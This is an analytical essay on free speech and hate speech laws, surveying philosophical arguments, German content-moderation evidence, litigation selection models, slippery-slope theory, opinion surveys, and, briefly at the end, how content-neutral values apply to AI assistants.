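Even if free speech does not protect hate speech, a court may punish a speaker only if he has done something wrong. Howard therefore looks for a duty that the speaker might have broken. Threats and harassment clearly breach a duty, but they are already crimes in most places, so a hate speech law would affect only the penalty. Duties not to offend, defame or incite would cover more hate speech.

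Joel Feinberg thought the law may sometimes prohibit serious offence, depending on how easily people can avoid it. He would have let the neo-Nazis march in Skokie, since they had announced the march and residents could stay away, but he thought the state could step in if such marches became frequent or came without warning. Critics object that this theory counts offence whatever its cause. Feinberg accepted that widespread disgust at an interracial couple holding hands would be a reason to prohibit it, though one that other considerations clearly outweigh. A rule against causing offence therefore passes the substitution test, which is a flaw here because the rule gives a racist's disgust the same kind of standing as a Holocaust survivor's distress. To treat them differently, a lawmaker has to say that the racist is wrong about the couple.

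In *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012), Waldron objects to hate speech because it damages people's standing in society, not because it hurts their feelings. He argues that a decent society gives all its members a visible assurance that others will treat them justly. People who have this assurance take their children to school or walk into a shop without wondering whether someone will turn them away or attack them. If posters calling Muslims vermin appear along the street, a Muslim mother who passes them every morning has to watch for enemies among her neighbours, even if nobody has threatened her. Waldron compares such posters to libel, except that they attack the good name of a whole group rather than one person. The US Supreme Court accepted a similar idea in *Beauharnais v. Illinois* (1952), when it upheld a law used against racist leaflets, but American law no longer recognises group libel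 as an exception to free speech.

Waldron says that hate speech is itself the loss of people's assurance, not merely a cause of that loss. Alexander, reviewing the book, thought this was a poor reason for a ban. If a mother suffers because hateful posters have shown her what her neighbours think, taking them down only hides this from her and gives her a false sense of security. Robert Mark Simpson similarly argues that people should feel safe because they *are* safe. Some would rather let bigots speak so that everyone knows who they are.

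Waldron could answer that a ban shows the mother that the government is on her side. But the government can also show this by prosecuting people who assault Muslims or refuse to serve them, and Howard wonders why that would not be enough. A better answer may be that the posters not only reveal opinions but may also embolden other people who hate Muslims by showing them that they have company. If so, taking the posters down makes the mother safer as well as calmer. But this is a claim about what the posters cause, and it moves the argument from defamation to incitement.

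Howard thinks the best case for banning hate speech rests on a duty not to incite wrongdoing. This duty applies even to websites that the targets never see. An attacker's responsibility for an attack does not excuse those who incited it, just as a man who talks his friend into a murder is plainly to blame too, though the friend is no less guilty. The duty becomes much more controversial when the wrongdoing is political. Some theorists count support for unjust laws, such as laws to expel a minority, among the wrongs that hate speech incites. On that view, a candidate who lawfully campaigns for mass deportation may be inciting wrongdoing in every speech, and whoever enforces the duty has to decide which policies are unjust.

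### Can officials be trusted with a ban?

People often have duties that the law should not enforce. Howard (2026) holds in *Setting Fire to Reason* that free speech has moral limits but that translating them into law is complex.

Part of the difficulty is drafting the law. Germany prohibits attacks on human dignity that insult, maliciously malign or defame parts of the population. New Zealand prohibits threatening, abusive or insulting words that are likely to excite hostility against a racial or national group or bring it into contempt. A blunt history of a nation's war crimes might bring that nation into contempt among some readers. Prosecutors are unlikely to charge the historian if the book's tone is sober, but her freedom then depends partly on their judgment.

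Schauer's distrust of officials applies here too, since politicians may use a ban to silence opponents, and well-meaning officials may misjudge which opinions are hateful. Howard nevertheless thinks the European experience suggests that a state can enforce such bans responsibly.

A well-drafted, honestly enforced law against hate speech could still fail. It might anger people who would otherwise have vented their anger by talking, or be less effective than arguing with them. Kramer's view that a state degrades itself by silencing bigots would not help here, because the question is only what works.

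These arguments are weaker against a narrow ban than a broad one. They are also compatible with thinking that nobody has a moral right to engage in hate speech. A person can despise it, deny that free speech protects it, and still oppose a ban because of who would enforce it.

### A state that argues back

Corey Brettschneider wants the state to protect hateful opinions from punishment and to argue against them. He shares Dworkin's view that a democracy must leave its citizens free to accept or reject even the idea that they are equals. But he thinks a government that only protected hateful opinions would risk becoming complicit in the hatred. He therefore wants presidents, judges and schools to explain why citizens are equal, and the state to stop subsidising groups that oppose equal citizenship. In *Bob Jones University v. United States* (1983), for example, the Supreme Court let the tax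 authorities withdraw a tax exemption from a Christian university that forbade interracial dating, though the university could still teach its doctrine at its own expense.

Alexander (2013), in *Free Speech and 'Democratic Persuasion'*, denies that Brettschneider's reliance on government speech and subsidies resolves the paradox of tolerating illiberal speech. He had already traced that paradox to the impossible demand for evaluative neutrality.

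He is right that Brettschneider's state is not neutral, since it tells racists that they are wrong and spends public money on persuading them. Brettschneider can accept this because he wants neutrality only from the laws that punish people, and a racist loses no freedom to speak when a president disagrees with him. Subsidies are a harder problem for him. Losing an exemption worth a million dollars a year costs a church as much as an annual fine of that amount. Brettschneider can say that nobody is entitled to a subsidy, but if nearly every other church has one, losing it for holding the wrong opinion will feel like a penalty. Under his proposal, people would therefore argue about which opinions the state must subsidize instead of which it may punish.

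Howard notes another restriction on the state. If it must avoid disputed religious and philosophical doctrines, as Rawls thought, then when a bigot asks why he should regard others as equals, an official may only be able to restate the principle that they are. The bigot's sister or priest can draw on those doctrines and so can say much more.

### Evidence from Germany

Fisher and Howard (2026), in *Free speech facts*, argue that many disagreements about free speech depend on facts rather than values. The argument from incitement, for instance, depends on the assumption that hateful speech leads to violence, and the argument for enforcement depends on the assumption that restricting it helps. Economists have tested both assumptions in Germany, where over a million refugees arrived in 2015 and 2016 and attacks on them rose sharply.

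In *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz compared German municipalities that were similar except in how much their residents used social media. Anti-refugee sentiment on right-wing Facebook pages predicted violent crimes against refugees where use was higher. The effect shrank during internet outages, and posts on other subjects had no such effect. The outages are valuable evidence because they keep people from reading posts but probably don't change what people already think of refugees. The study supports the claim that online hate contributes to violence, but it does not show whether threats, false rumours or mere opinions were responsible.

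Researchers have used Germany's network enforcement law, known as NetzDG, to study the effects of restricting hate speech. From January 2018, social networks with more than two million registered users in Germany risked fines of up to €50 million if they failed to remove illegal hateful posts promptly after users reported them, within 24 hours in obvious cases. Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024) estimated the law's effects in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, measuring the "toxicity" of tweets with a Google program that estimates what share of readers would find a text rude or disrespectful.

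| Outcome | Comparison | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of tweets about refugees | The quarter of users who had been most toxic, against other users | 19% lower |
| Toxicity of tweets about refugees | Followers of the far-right party AfD, against other users | About 5% lower |
| Number of people using the platforms | Regulated platforms in Germany, against other websites and countries | 8% higher |
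| Attacks on refugees | Municipalities with more AfD Facebook followers, against those with fewer | 1% fewer for each standard deviation more followers |
| Violent hate crimes of all kinds | Germany, against a weighted average of 21 other countries | About 250 fewer a year |

The 19 per cent figure is probably too high. People chosen because their tweets were unusually nasty in one period tend to look milder in the next, with or without a new law. The figure for AfD followers avoids this problem, because the researchers did not select them by their past tweets. That figure is less than a quarter of the difference in score between "refugee scum must be removed from Germany" and "these refugees should get out of Germany". The data contain only tweets that Twitter had not removed, so they cannot show how much of the fall came from users becoming more polite and how much from Twitter deleting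 the worst posts.

The estimate for attacks draws on 10,080 incidents between 2016 and 2019, most of them damage to refugees' homes. Attacks were already declining before the law as fewer refugees arrived, but the trends were similar in municipalities with many and few AfD followers. On VoxEU, the researchers reported no such effect when they compared towns by total number of Facebook users or by AfD vote, which makes it more likely that far-right social media in particular mattered. The 1 per cent effect is still small. The estimate of 250 fewer crimes is more impressive but less certain, because it depends on comparing countries that record hate crimes differently.

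The law seems to have worked partly by making attacks harder to organise, since its effect on attacks by groups was twice as large as on attacks by individuals. In a national survey, the researchers found no sign that social media users had become friendlier towards refugees, but the second round of interviews took place in 2018, when the fines had only just begun. If the law worked mainly by disrupting coordination, the findings support removing posts that arrange or encourage attacks more than they support removing hateful opinions. Most opponents of hate speech laws would already allow the state to stop people from planning an arson.

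Supporters of the law can point out that it did not visibly drive people away. AfD followers and the most toxic users both tweeted more about refugees after it took effect, and the regulated platforms gained users. Jiménez Durán and colleagues think this is consistent with moderation bringing people into conversations that hate speech had kept them out of, as revisionists would expect. But the data do not identify the new users, so they do not show that refugees or other targets spoke more. The gain was also measured against Amazon, Netflix and Wikipedia, which people use for quite different purposes.

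The topics of tweets also shifted slightly to the left, with a larger share about antisemitism, feminism and neo-Nazis and a smaller share about refugees and terrorism. Events in the news may explain this, but if the law caused the shift, it did not affect all political opinions equally, even if every post that Twitter deleted was illegal. The researchers found no strong rise in complaints about censorship, but their data cannot show when someone deletes a lawful sentence before posting it. They say a full assessment would have to include any damage to free speech, which is harder to measure than crime.

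Howard and Simpson think such laws encourage platforms to remove lawful posts, because a company can face a huge fine for leaving up an illegal one. Twitter received nearly 500,000 reports in 2018 and removed at least 50,000 tweets, but one cannot tell from these totals how many removals were mistakes.

The German studies also cannot show what would happen if the United States banned hate speech. Germany had banned such speech long before 2017, and the new law only gave companies a reason to enforce the existing rules. The studies are therefore evidence about stricter enforcement on a few large websites, in a country whose citizens were used to the ban.

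Müller and Schwarz (2025), in *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, recommend basing moderation on existing laws and keeping the rules clear and narrow. Because removing posts may distort discussion, they also suggest that language models could "soften" hateful posts. This might preserve an opinion while removing the abuse, which would bring moderation closer to a rule about the manner of speech. But a sentence such as "refugees are trash" is little more than abuse, and no polite version would mean the same. Readers of the softened post would also no longer know what its author thinks, and Shiffrin wanted free speech to protect that knowledge.

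## Why disputes gather at the limits

Almost nobody campaigns for a right to commit perjury, yet people who agree on most free speech questions argue bitterly over hate speech. Philosophers, economists, lawyers and psychologists have suggested several explanations for why people fight over the limits of a value they share. These could all be true at once, but they lead to different predictions.

| Source of disputes | Prediction |
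|---|---|
| Structure: within the limit, each side gets its way | People argue wherever somebody has to choose between contents |
| Selection: people settle clear cases privately | The disputes that reach court are mostly close ones |
| Precedent: one restriction makes another more likely | People oppose restrictions that they would accept on their own |
| Concepts: words such as "harm" and "hate" have no agreed boundary | Sincere and well-informed people keep arguing, and the boundary moves |
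| Partisanship: people protect their own side | Opinions change when the speaker changes sides |

### Only the limit forces a choice

In a town with religious freedom, nobody has to decide whether the Catholics or the Baptists hold the better service. If the town had an official church, the council would have to choose a prayer book, and people could argue over all of its contents. Religious freedom removes these arguments but not those about its limits, such as whether a sect may sacrifice goats. The council has to overrule either the sect or the people who think the sacrifice is cruel.

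When people gain a freedom, disputes can also shift to a new question. Godfrey-Smith observes that secular liberal societies worked hard to establish both sexual freedom and laws against discrimination. A man who disapproves of gay relationships does not have to enter one, so he and his gay neighbour can each live as they choose. They come into conflict again if he also employs the neighbour, because the law has to decide whether he may act on his disapproval.

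If structure explains where disputes arise, they should also arise well within the limits when there is room for only one option. Academic freedom lets two historians write opposite accounts of the same war, but a department with one vacancy has to judge whose work is better. Godfrey-Smith notes that much of the debate about academic freedom concerns whether outsiders may interfere in such decisions.

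Structure also helps explain why perjury laws cause so little dispute. A court has to judge what a witness said, but hardly anyone holds a faith or a political view that requires lying under oath. A hate speech law, by contrast, may forbid an opinion that some citizens sincerely hold and want others to adopt. Those citizens and the law's supporters cannot both get what they want.

But this doesn't explain how fierce the arguments are. A homeopath may sincerely believe in a remedy that the law forbids her to advertise as a cure for cancer. The law restricts her speech because of its content, just as it restricts the racist's, yet few people protest for or against the advertising ban.

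### Clear cases settle

Perhaps most disputes never come to public attention because the people involved can see who would win. George Priest and Benjamin Klein developed this idea for lawsuits in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), arguing that cases that go to trial are not a random sample of all disputes because some are more likely to settle.

In a simple model of how this could work, 21 cases have strengths from −10 to 10, and the claimant wins at trial if the strength is above 0. Each side overrates its own case by 1, so in a case of strength 5, the claimant thinks it is 6 and the defendant thinks it is 4. Both expect the claimant to win, so they can settle on that basis and save the cost of a trial. They go to court only if they disagree about who would win.

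| Actual strength | Claimant's forecast | Defendant's forecast | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 to −1 | Claimant loses | Claimant loses | No trial |
| 0 | Claimant wins | Claimant loses | Trial, and the claimant loses |
| 1 | Claimant wins | Claimant loses | Trial, and the claimant wins |
| 2 to 10 | Claimant wins | Claimant wins | No trial |

Only two of the 21 cases reach court, both next to the line, and the claimant wins one of them. If the claimants had stronger cases, ranging from −3 to 17, they would win 17 of the 21 if all went to trial, but they would still win only one of the two that do. Somebody who read only the court reports would think the law was evenly balanced and most disputes were hard to decide.

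This result depends on fairly accurate forecasts. If each side overrated its case by 6, ten of these stronger cases would go to trial and the claimants would win six.

In the model, both sides know where the line is and disagree about the strength of the case, but people who argue about free speech often agree about what a speaker did and disagree about where the line is. The same cases reach court either way. If the claimant thinks the line is at −1 and the defendant thinks it is at 1, their forecasts again differ only for cases of strength 0 and 1.

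Priest and Klein's own model is more complex because each side estimates a probability. Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, explain that the parties go to trial if the least the claimant will accept is more than the most the defendant will pay. If the claimant thinks that she will win with probability P, and the defendant thinks that she will win with probability Q, this happens when

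P − Q > (C − S) / J

where J is the money at stake, C is the two sides' total cost of a trial, and S is their total cost of settling. If £100,000 is at stake, a trial costs £30,000 and a settlement costs £6,000, the parties go to trial when their forecasts differ by more than 24 percentage points.

The two sides' forecasts differ more in close cases. Suppose the claimant thinks her case lies exactly on the line, so she gives herself a 50 per cent chance. If the defendant's estimate of its strength is lower by one standard deviation (a measure of the typical error), he gives her a 16 per cent chance. The gap is 34 points, so they go to trial. If both estimates were two standard deviations lower, the forecasts would be about 2 per cent and 0.1 per cent, and the parties would settle, because the same disagreement about the case's strength would barely affect their forecasts.

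Klerman and Lee find that most of the evidence supports the general claim about selection. In one study, experts reviewed the files of medical malpractice claims, including settled ones. Claims in which a doctor had made an error went to trial 10 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for those without an error. Another study used a change in thirteenth-century English practice, when judges began to take jury verdicts even in private prosecutions that the parties had settled. Juries found the defendant guilty in 82 per cent of the cases that had not settled and 37 per cent of those that had. A study of lawsuits in New York City found little or no selection, but this was unusual.

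Priest and Klein's best-known prediction, that claimants would win about half of trials, has held up less well. Lee and Klerman (2016), in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses*, proved the 50 per cent result, but only as a limit that win rates approach as forecasts become extremely accurate, provided both sides have the same amount at stake. Real forecasts are probably not that accurate. Priest and Klein thought that about 99 per cent of American cases settled, but a better estimate is around two-thirds, because judges dispose of many cases before trial. Nearly all studies find win rates other than 50 per cent, although Joel Waldfogel found rates close to it where trials were rare. Siegelman and Waldfogel (1999), in *Toward a taxonomy of disputes*, tested the model's predictions about trial rates and win rates together and found that the model fitted four of six types of case.

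Evidence of selection therefore does not always show that *close* cases go to trial. In the malpractice study, the cases that went to trial were more often weak ones. A doctor may know that he made no mistake and refuse to settle, while the patient, who cannot tell, continues the suit. Models in which one side has better information predict this.

In the courts, selection could still explain much of the contrast with perjury. A lawyer would tell a perjurer not to bother claiming a right to free speech, so judges rarely hear the argument. A teenager who burned a cross in 1990 had a reasonable chance of winning, and his case reached the Supreme Court. But the theory fits free speech cases less well than claims for money. An advocacy group may refuse a generous settlement because it wants a ruling that protects other speakers, and a government may refuse one to keep its law.

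Selection also cannot explain arguments outside court. American law is fairly clear that most hate speech is protected, but Americans still argue about it. Many of them want to change which speech is protected, rather than predict what a judge will decide.

### Fear of the next restriction

Someone who sees nothing valuable in a racist slur may still oppose a ban on slurs because of what legislators might ban next. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, Volokh (2003) studied how such a fear could be reasonable. He defines a slippery slope broadly, as a case where decision A, which you might like, makes other people more likely to bring about decision B, which you oppose. Even if you could draw a sensible distinction between A and B, the risk depends on whether other voters, legislators and judges will draw it.

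The simplest mechanism is legal precedent. Suppose a court upholds a ban on racial and religious epithets because they add little to rational debate. A later court could use the same reason to uphold a ban on profanity or flag-burning. The first court could try to prevent this by giving a narrower reason, such as that only *bigoted* epithets have little value. Volokh's more interesting examples show how bans could extend to more speech even then.

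Imagine nine judges who have to choose between protecting all epithets, punishing only bigoted ones, and punishing all of them.

| Number of judges | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Protect all | Punish all | Punish only bigoted ones |
| 2 | Punish only bigoted ones | Protect all | Punish all |
| 4 | Punish all | Punish only bigoted ones | Protect all |

The three judges in the first row want free speech but think the worst thing a state can do is single out some epithets. A proposal to punish all epithets loses five to four, but a proposal to punish only bigoted ones wins six to three. Once that is the law, a proposal to extend it to all epithets wins seven to two, because the three judges who dislike unequal treatment now vote for it. Five judges would prefer to go back to protecting everything, but the court will not do so if even one of them feels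 bound by precedent.

The majority's preferences form a cycle, like those of the two men choosing shirts in Gibbard's paradox. None of the judges changed their minds. The two judges who wanted a narrow ban got the outcome they liked least, and would have done better by voting against their first choice.

Volokh calls this an equality slippery slope, in which each new exception gives the next group a stronger complaint. It can also begin with a feeling he calls "censorship envy". Supporters of campus speech codes have argued that powerful interests already have their own exceptions to free speech, such as copyright and libel, so a Black student who suffers vicious abuse on her way home deserves one too.

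Other mechanisms do change people's minds. Most people have no time to study drugs, so they may reasonably infer from Congress's ban on peyote that the drug is dangerous. They might likewise infer from a ban on one kind of speech that the state is entitled to ban such speech. In *The Attitude-Altering Slippery Slope and Extremeness Aversion Behavioral Effects*, Volokh adds that a step can look more moderate once lawmakers have taken a smaller one. A ban on all handguns seems extreme when the law permits every gun, but less so when small, cheap handguns are already illegal and some people want to ban rifles too.

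If people fear precedents, they will fight hardest over restrictions that could easily spread. This would explain why hate speech laws are more disputed than perjury laws. Legislators have punished perjury for centuries without going on to punish lies in private conversation, whereas a ban on hateful words could more easily extend to contempt, ridicule and harsh criticism. Fear of precedents would also explain why civil libertarians sometimes defend people they despise.

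It is harder to show that the fear is justified. Many of Volokh's examples are hypothetical, but some are real. Dutch courts first declined to punish doctors who helped terminally ill patients to die, then extended this to other patients with unbearable suffering, and eventually to a physically healthy woman whose two sons had died. American free speech law has moved towards *more* protection, from political advocacy to entertainment and then to much sexual material, partly because judges could not find a workable dividing line. When Volokh wrote, American courts had resisted arguments from censorship envy.

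A slippery slope may also run in the other direction, since tolerating abuse could lead to something worse. A firm constitutional right could make compromise easier, because people can accept a small restriction without worrying that a large one will follow.

### "Hate speech" after Charlie Kirk's killing

On 10 September 2025, a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at Utah Valley University. Five days later, Attorney General Pam Bondi said in a podcast interview that "there's free speech and then there's hate speech". Asked whether the police would arrest more people, she promised the government would "absolutely target" anyone who targeted others with hate speech. Mallin (2025) reports in *Bondi faces criticism for saying DOJ will 'target' anyone who engages in 'hate speech'* that she applied this to both sides of politics.

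American conservatives had long opposed hate speech laws. Kirk had written in 2024 that hate speech "does not exist legally in America" and that the First Amendment protects even evil speech. People posted his words in reply to Bondi. According to the Star-Telegram, Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, wrote that those in power use the term "hate speech" for thoughts they do not want anyone to express.

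The next day, Bondi said she had meant speech that crosses into threats of violence, and listed criminal laws against threats. Deseret News (2025) described this as the Justice Department walking back part of her remarks. The First Amendment does not protect threats, so she had retreated to a limit that hardly anyone disputes.

The episode shows why people worry about who will use a restriction. Fortune (2025) reported that Stephen Miller, a senior White House official, had promised action against left-wing activists whom the administration blamed for political violence, partly because they called conservatives Nazis or fascists. Supporters of hate speech laws usually have racists in mind, not people who call politicians fascists. Greg Lukianoff, who leads the free speech group Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), warned in an essay quoted in More in Common's *How Americans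 View Free Speech* that "the weapon that you reach for today will be used against you tomorrow".

But this example supports the fear of giving officials a vague category more than it supports the claim of a legal slippery slope, in which one ban leads to another. The United States had no general ban on hate speech for Bondi to extend, and she did not cite earlier decisions as precedent. She used a familiar phrase and applied it to new people. Her retreat also suggests that a firm constitutional rule, and a public that knew about it, made the next step harder.

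### Concepts with no agreed boundary

Bondi's critics thought she had misused the term "hate speech", but even people who use it carefully disagree about its meaning. The philosopher W. B. Gallie gave a general account of such disagreements in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), using art, democracy, social justice and the Christian life as examples.

Gallie imagined a sport in which spectators choose the "champions" by judging which team plays best, not by counting points. One team relies on speed and another on accuracy. Each team's supporters think its style is the best way to play, and they try to convince everyone else. No referee can settle the dispute, but the supporters are still arguing about the same game.

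According to Gallie, a concept is essentially contested if it meets several conditions. People use it to praise an achievement with several parts, which they can rank differently. The concept's meaning can also change unpredictably with circumstances. Each side knows that others dispute its use of the word. All sides trace the concept back to an example whose authority they accept, and their competition may help to develop what was valuable in it. This shared example distinguishes a contested concept from a confusion between two meanings of a word.

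People who give different weight to the parts of a concept will agree about central cases and disagree about cases at the limit. Free speech is a fairly good example. Most people would agree that it is meant to prevent a king from jailing a critic for mocking him. But they might value the critic's freedom because he could say what he thought, because his readers could hear it, or because an ordinary man could answer a powerful one. All three reasons support protecting the critic. They conflict when a rich newspaper owner ridicules a small minority, since the owner is saying what he thinks but his victims may be unable to answer.

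Gallie's account predicts that arguments will continue even among honest people who know all the facts. This is hard to test, because someone in a long dispute can always be suspected of bias or ignorance. The account gives no reason to think that all opinions are equally good. A person may learn from the other side's arguments, or find that her own interpretation fits the shared example badly. Some disputes at the limits also don't depend on a contested concept. For example, two people can agree about what counts as hatred and still disagree about whether a ban works.

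A boundary may also move without anyone arguing for it. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018), David Levari, Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and colleagues showed people hundreds of dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each one was blue. When the researchers gradually made blue dots rare for some participants, those participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. This happened even when the researchers warned them about the change or offered them money for staying consistent.

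The same pattern appeared in more complex judgements. When threatening faces became rare, participants started to see milder faces as threatening. When they saw fewer unethical research proposals, they rejected proposals they would previously have accepted.

Later work supports the effect but narrows it. Wanyi Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found it when participants received no feedback. Participants who learned after each answer whether they were right tended instead to miss the rare items. Levari argued in a 2022 paper that the effect could come from a general habit of judging each thing against the range of things seen recently. If so, people's concepts may not have changed in any deep sense.

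If the effect carries over to speech, then in a society where open racial abuse becomes rare, people will start counting milder remarks as hateful. One person might conclude that nothing has improved, while another, who remembers the old abuse, thinks her colleagues have become oversensitive. They could have the same values but have heard different examples of speech. Courts might drift less than public opinion, because past decisions give judges fixed examples to compare with new cases. But a dot on a screen has a measurable colour, whereas people may count more speech as hateful because they have learned about harm they used to overlook.

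These possibilities are hard to tell apart with surveys. FIRE (2025) reported in December that 91 per cent of American undergraduates agreed that words can be violence. The category of violence may have widened, or students may have been thinking of threats or using a figure of speech. A single poll does not show what students would have said if violence had been more or less common.

### Agreement in general, disagreement in particular

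If disputes gather at the limits, surveys should find that people agree about a value in the abstract and disagree about its application. Prothro and Grigg (1960), in *Fundamental Principles of Democracy*, tested this in two university cities, Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida. They surveyed a random sample of one per cent of the registered voters in each city about general principles, such as whether a minority should be free to criticise majority decisions. Between 94.7 and 98.0 per cent agreed with each principle.

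The interviewers then asked about ten specific applications of the principles. They asked whether the city should let someone give a speech against churches and religion, or let an admitted communist speak in favour of communism. They also asked whether people should let a Black or a communist mayor take office if voters elected him. Agreement did not reach 90 per cent on any of the ten, in either city. On six of them, including the speeches by the communist and the critic of religion, the answers in both cities were closer to an even split than to unanimity.

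Majorities gave answers that Prothro and Grigg counted as undemocratic on six statements in Tallahassee and four in Ann Arbor. In Tallahassee, 42 per cent said that a Black person should not be allowed to run for mayor. Better-educated voters gave more democratic answers on every question, but they did not reach a consensus either. Of these voters, 75.8 per cent in Ann Arbor and 81.5 per cent in Tallahassee would have let only taxpayers vote in local referendums on spending taxes.

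*Elites, Participation, and the Democratic Creed* (Femia, 1979) argued that the questionnaire was carelessly constructed and relied on a narrow idea of democracy. This could matter for the referendum question, where Prothro and Grigg reasoned that anyone who thinks every citizen should have an equal chance to influence policy must let non-taxpayers vote. Someone who agrees with the broad statement about equal influence may not have meant it without exception. Prothro and Grigg accepted that there were good arguments for some of the answers they called undemocratic, and claimed only that those answers were inconsistent with the general principles.

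The study also relied on two unusual cities, so its general pattern is more important than its percentages, which do not describe the whole country. Prothro and Grigg thought that voters who would silence a communist were expressing dislike of communism, not of free speech. The structural explanation predicts this, because people don't have to choose between contents until they move from the general principle to a case such as a communist's speech.

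It is less clear that partisanship caused the disagreement. Prothro and Grigg found that party, like age and sex, had a negligible effect on the answers. People can strongly dislike a message without belonging to a party that opposes it.

People may also not act on the opinions they express. A few months before the survey, a Black candidate campaigned for mayor of Tallahassee, and white residents made no effort to stop him. Prothro and Grigg suggested that democracy may depend partly on the apathy of people with undemocratic opinions.

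### Asking people about a group they hate

Asking people whether they would let a communist speak is a poor measure of tolerance, because some people do not mind communists. A socialist who would allow it is not necessarily more tolerant than a conservative who would not. In *An Alternative Conceptualization of Political Tolerance* (1979), John Sullivan, James Piereson and George Marcus proposed a measure they called "content-controlled". They gave people a list of groups from across the political spectrum, including communists, the Ku Klux Klan, atheists, and both supporters and opponents of abortion, and asked them to pick the group they liked least or name another. The interviewer then asked whether members of that group should be allowed to make a speech, hold a rally or teach in a public school, and whether the government should outlaw the group or tap its members' telephones.

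The measure is close to a substitution test for people. Each person answers questions about a group they strongly oppose, so the target varies from person to person. Those who pass support a right even for a message they hate.

Earlier surveys had found that more Americans would let communists and atheists speak in the 1970s than in the 1950s, which suggested that Americans had become much more tolerant. With the new measure, Sullivan and his colleagues found little change. Many people had stopped worrying about communists and directed their intolerance at other groups. A society can therefore seem more tolerant than before when its citizens have only changed whom they dislike.

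The measure has limits too. A person who most dislikes a violent group may oppose letting it hold a rally because he fears violence, not because he rejects its opinions. Two people may also dislike their chosen groups to different degrees. Still, the measure separates support for a right from sympathy with whoever is using it, which Prothro and Grigg's questions could not do.

### Does the speaker's side matter?

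If people judged speech only by whom it helps, support for free speech would change with political power. Some polls suggest that it does. FIRE reports that the share of Democrats who saw the government as the biggest threat to free speech rose from 28 per cent in 2022, under a Democratic president, to 48 per cent in 2025, under a Republican one. Among Republicans it fell from 69 to 60 per cent. Soon after Kirk's death, Morning Consult (2025) found that 32 per cent of Republican voters and 24 per cent of Democrats supported "cancel culture", meaning public shaming or boycotts over offensive words or acts. When Morning Consult had asked a similar question before, Democrats were the more supportive party.

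These changes do not prove that anybody is a hypocrite, because the poll question was about "the government," which had changed. A Democrat who worried more about it in 2025 may have been responding to what officials did.

General support for free speech also remained high in both parties. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns for free speech, commissioned a survey of 1,045 registered voters in the same month. The ACLU's *Free Speech Polling Memo* (2025) reports overwhelming support for First Amendment rights and majorities in both parties opposed to several recent attacks on those rights. Advocacy groups choose their own questions, so the survey may overstate the agreement, but it suggests that agreement does not always disappear when people consider particular cases.

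Experiments can test partisanship more directly by changing only the speaker or the target. Ruth Appel, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts (2023), in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, showed Americans false headlines that favoured their own party or the other. They found some evidence that Democrats were more willing to leave up falsehoods that helped their side. But a larger gap between the parties remained whichever one a headline favoured. Even when Republicans agreed that a headline was false, they were half as likely as Democrats to want it removed, and more than twice as likely to call its removal censorship. The two parties seem to disagree partly about the rule itself, not only about whom it helps.

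In *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation* (2023), Anastasia Kozyreva, Stefan Herzog, Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues asked more than 2,500 Americans what to do about hypothetical accounts that spread falsehoods about subjects such as vaccines and the Holocaust. The researchers varied the topic, the severity of the harm, and the account holder's politics and past offences. Participants were more willing to act against an account when the harm was severe or the offence repeated, while the account holder's party made little or no difference.

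Simon Munzert, Richard Traunmüller, Pablo Barberá and colleagues found similar results for hate speech in *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation* (2025). They showed 2,622 people in Germany and the United States artificial social media posts. A post's content and severity affected people's judgements more than its context did, although partisans somewhat favoured their own side. In *Illusory interparty disagreement* (2024), Brittany Solomon, Matthew Hall, Abigail Hemmen and James Druckman found that Democrats and Republicans largely agreed about which hateful posts to remove but did not realise it.

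So partisanship affects people's judgements, but the experiments suggest that the message matters more. The experiments may underestimate partisanship's effect, because an invented stranger with a party label arouses less loyalty than a famous politician. But the reaction to Bondi shows that loyalty has limits even in a real and bitter dispute. Fox News (2025) reported that conservatives were her loudest critics.

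### Do people who disagree still share the value?

A philosopher writing in Arc Digital rejects the argument that, since nearly everyone accepts some limits, supporters and opponents of hate speech laws share a belief in free speech and merely draw the line in different places. Suppose one person will keep a promise if it costs her nine dollars but break it if it costs ten, while another will keep his until the cost reaches ten thousand. Both give promises some weight and neither treats them as absolute, but it would be misleading to say they share the same principle. Likewise, a man who would protect speech only when it causes no inconvenience hardly shares a value with someone who would risk her job for it.

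The example shows that drawing a line is not enough, but not that people who draw different lines must care to different degrees. A reader replied to the essay with the case of a patient whose doctors never test for a rare disease. The patient and his doctors start out equally committed to scientific medicine. One doctor after another dismisses his complaints without a diagnosis, until in desperation he turns to unscientific remedies. Each side thinks the other has betrayed science, when in fact they lacked a piece of information. Two people who value free speech equally might similarly disagree about hate speech laws because one believes they prevent attacks and the other believes officials will abuse them.

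People can also disagree because they give different weight to the parts of a contested concept, as Gallie described. One person may want a ban so that minorities can speak without fear, while another opposes it so that nobody goes to prison for an opinion. Both may make large sacrifices for free speech. They share an example of what free speech is for, but disagree about how to apply that example to other cases.

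The surveys suggest a way to tell such people from those who use free speech only as a slogan, which is to ask a person where she would draw the line, then ask again about a speaker she hates. If her answer stays the same, and she would make some real sacrifice to keep the line there, she holds the value even if her opponent would draw the line elsewhere. If her answer changes, she may have a good reason, such as a greater danger of violence. But if the only difference she can point to is whose side the speaker is on, she is no longer applying a content-free value.

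## AI systems governed by neutral or procedural values

A government can respect free speech by leaving people alone, because speakers supply the content themselves. An AI assistant such as ChatGPT cannot do this. When someone asks it whether cities should control rents, it has to produce some words, even if they are only a refusal. This suggests an argument:

1. An assistant has to give one response out of many possible ones.
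2. A content-free value does not rank those responses.
3. So either the user supplies the content, or the assistant falls back on a default that somebody chose.

Suppose a landlord asks for a speech against rent control and a tenant asks for one in favour. An assistant that writes both equally well passes the substitution test, and the company behind it has not had to decide who is right. But someone who asks whether rent control is a good idea has not chosen a side. The assistant could say yes, say no, set out both cases or decline, and the user's freedom to choose a side does not determine which of these it should do.

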